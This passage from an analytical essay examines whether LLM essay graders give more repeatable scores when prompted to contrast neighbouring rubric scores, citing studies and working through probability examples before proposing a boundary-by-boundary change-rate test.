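Perplexity's Decider, another text-free model in the study, gave identical verdicts on every repeated item in two runs a few minutes apart. It matched the human rating on 47.1% of the essay judgments.

### A boundary rule of the model's own

Han and Kim attribute their result to the rewriting model's lack of human scores. An ambiguous clause has several possible readings, and without those scores the model can't determine which one the raters used. It may therefore choose a clear reading that every grader applies consistently but that differs from the raters'.

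A contrastive rationale can also lead a model to repeat a wrong score. To choose between a 3 and a 4 for the Seagoing Cowboys essay, the model needs a threshold for how many misspellings count as "accumulated errors". If it uses a threshold of three, it can quote three misspellings accurately and give the essay a 3 in every run, although the human score is 4.

Different models may also produce the same wrong rule. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets and found that the LLMs had given the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50.3% if their errors were independent. Unstated rating conventions or similar training data might explain the shared mistakes, but the study couldn't separate these causes. On the Thai law answer that Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined, three LLMs gave scores within half a point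 of each other, using a reading that none of the three examiners shared.

Adjacent Contrastive Reasoning may not produce a consistent rule, because the model decides again for each essay where one score ends and the next begins. It might count three misspellings as "accumulated" in one run and not count five in the next. Feng and colleagues had a model write its own criteria in advance, once for each question, and use them for every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. By analogy, writing down what separates a 3 from a 4 and reusing it should make scores more repeatable than asking for a new contrast each time.

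Storing a rule makes it more important to get the rule right, because a mistake in it affects every essay. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement between models to find the ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human scores or the raters' original instructions to settle what they mean. For a boundary between two scores, the operator could collect the rules implied by the model's rationales and ask experienced raters which one they use.

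### Why contrast might steady a score or unsettle it

Contrast may make scores more repeatable because a general question lets the grader focus on different things each time, such as a good quotation in one run and the spelling in the next. A question about the boundary between two scores directs the grader to the same clause of the rubric in every run, and if the clause is clear, the runs should reach the same answer. Feng and colleagues found that fixed criteria helped and that one model, gpt-oss-120b, judged more consistently at higher reasoning effort. Both findings support this argument.

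Contrast can also make scores less repeatable, because each comparison gives the grader another chance to change the score. Suppose the grader's initial score is 4 in 95% of runs and 3 in the other 5%. The initial scores of two runs then differ 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of the time. If the comparisons make the grader switch between the two scores in 10% of runs, whichever score it started from, it ends at 4 in 86% of runs, and the final scores of two runs differ 24% of the time.

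The same switching barely changes how repeatable a borderline essay's score is. If the grader starts at 4 in 60% of runs, two runs already differ 48% of the time, and random switching raises this only to 49%. Random switching therefore mainly affects essays that had steady scores.

Contrast makes scores more repeatable if the switching favours one score. Suppose again that the grader starts at 4 in 60% of runs and at 3 in the rest, but now switches from 3 to 4 half the time and from 4 to 3 only a tenth of the time. It then ends at 4 in 74% of runs, and two runs differ 38% of the time instead of 48%. This would be true even if 4 were the wrong score.

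Contrast may instead have no effect on repeatability. Jin and colleagues don't prompt the model to revise its score, so it may simply generate a justification for whichever score it started with. Repeated runs would then split between a 3 and a 4 as often as before, each with a fluent rationale that made the score look more settled than it was.

The closest evidence that contrast could make scores less repeatable comes from debate. Feng and colleagues tested ChatEval, in which several copies of a model take different roles and argue before a verdict. They used two models on both the easy and the hard pairs, and in all four cases debate was less consistent than the same model's ordinary explained verdict. Qwen3 4B's inconsistency rate on easy pairs rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Feng and colleagues list one of the four cases as an improvement, but only in comparison with verdicts given without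 an explanation. A debate can drift much further than two short comparisons can, so these results are a reason for caution about adding arguments, but they don't measure the effect of contrasting neighbouring scores.

Given these risks, it would be sensible to score each essay twice with an ordinary prompt and ask for a contrast only when the scores differ. Most clear cases would then keep their score, and the extra reasoning would go to essays whose scores are already less repeatable.

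### Counting changes at each boundary

A direct test would run each prompt about ten times on the same human-scored essays and count how often the score crosses each boundary. For the boundary between 3 and 4, every score becomes a yes/no answer to "is it at least a 4?". The change rate is the share of pairs of runs with different answers:

change rate = pairs of runs on opposite sides of the boundary ÷ all pairs of runs

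Suppose ten runs give an essay a 4 seven times and a 3 three times. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 7 × 3 = 21 fall on opposite sides of the boundary between 3 and 4, so the change rate is 47% at that boundary and zero at the others. If the three lower scores had been 2s, the rate would also have been 47% at the boundary between 2 and 3. Adding the rates for all the boundaries gives the average distance between two runs' scores, which is 0.47 points in the first case and 0.93 in the second.

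The researchers would also have to report how often the grader and the human raters put an essay on the same side of each score boundary. Otherwise a grader that gives every essay a 3 would look ideal, because its change rate would be zero at every boundary. They should count scores that are too high separately from those that are too low, because a model whose rule differs from the raters' will tend to err in one direction. If contrast halved the change rate between 3 and 4, but the grader still gave a 3 or lower to just as many of the essays the raters scored 4, then contrast would only have made it apply the wrong rule more consistently.

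The test needs the controls that the experiment on agreement lacked, especially an equally long analysis that doesn't mention neighbouring scores. It also needs the plain prompt at temperature 0, since lowering the temperature can remove much of the variation between runs. The temperature can't always be lowered. In the study of decision models, GPT-5.6 Luna ran only at temperature 1, and in a spot check two of its runs gave the same verdict on 71 of 82 items. The same calculation works if different models or different wordings of the rubric replace the repeated runs.

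Requiring a change rate of zero would set a stricter standard than people meet. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) describes an assessor who accidentally scored the same essay twice, on separate days. The assessor's scores matched on five of nine criteria and differed by one point on the other four. Two of those four rose and two fell, so the total stayed the same. One essay can't establish a human change rate, but this example shows why researchers should count changes on individual criteria as well as in the total.
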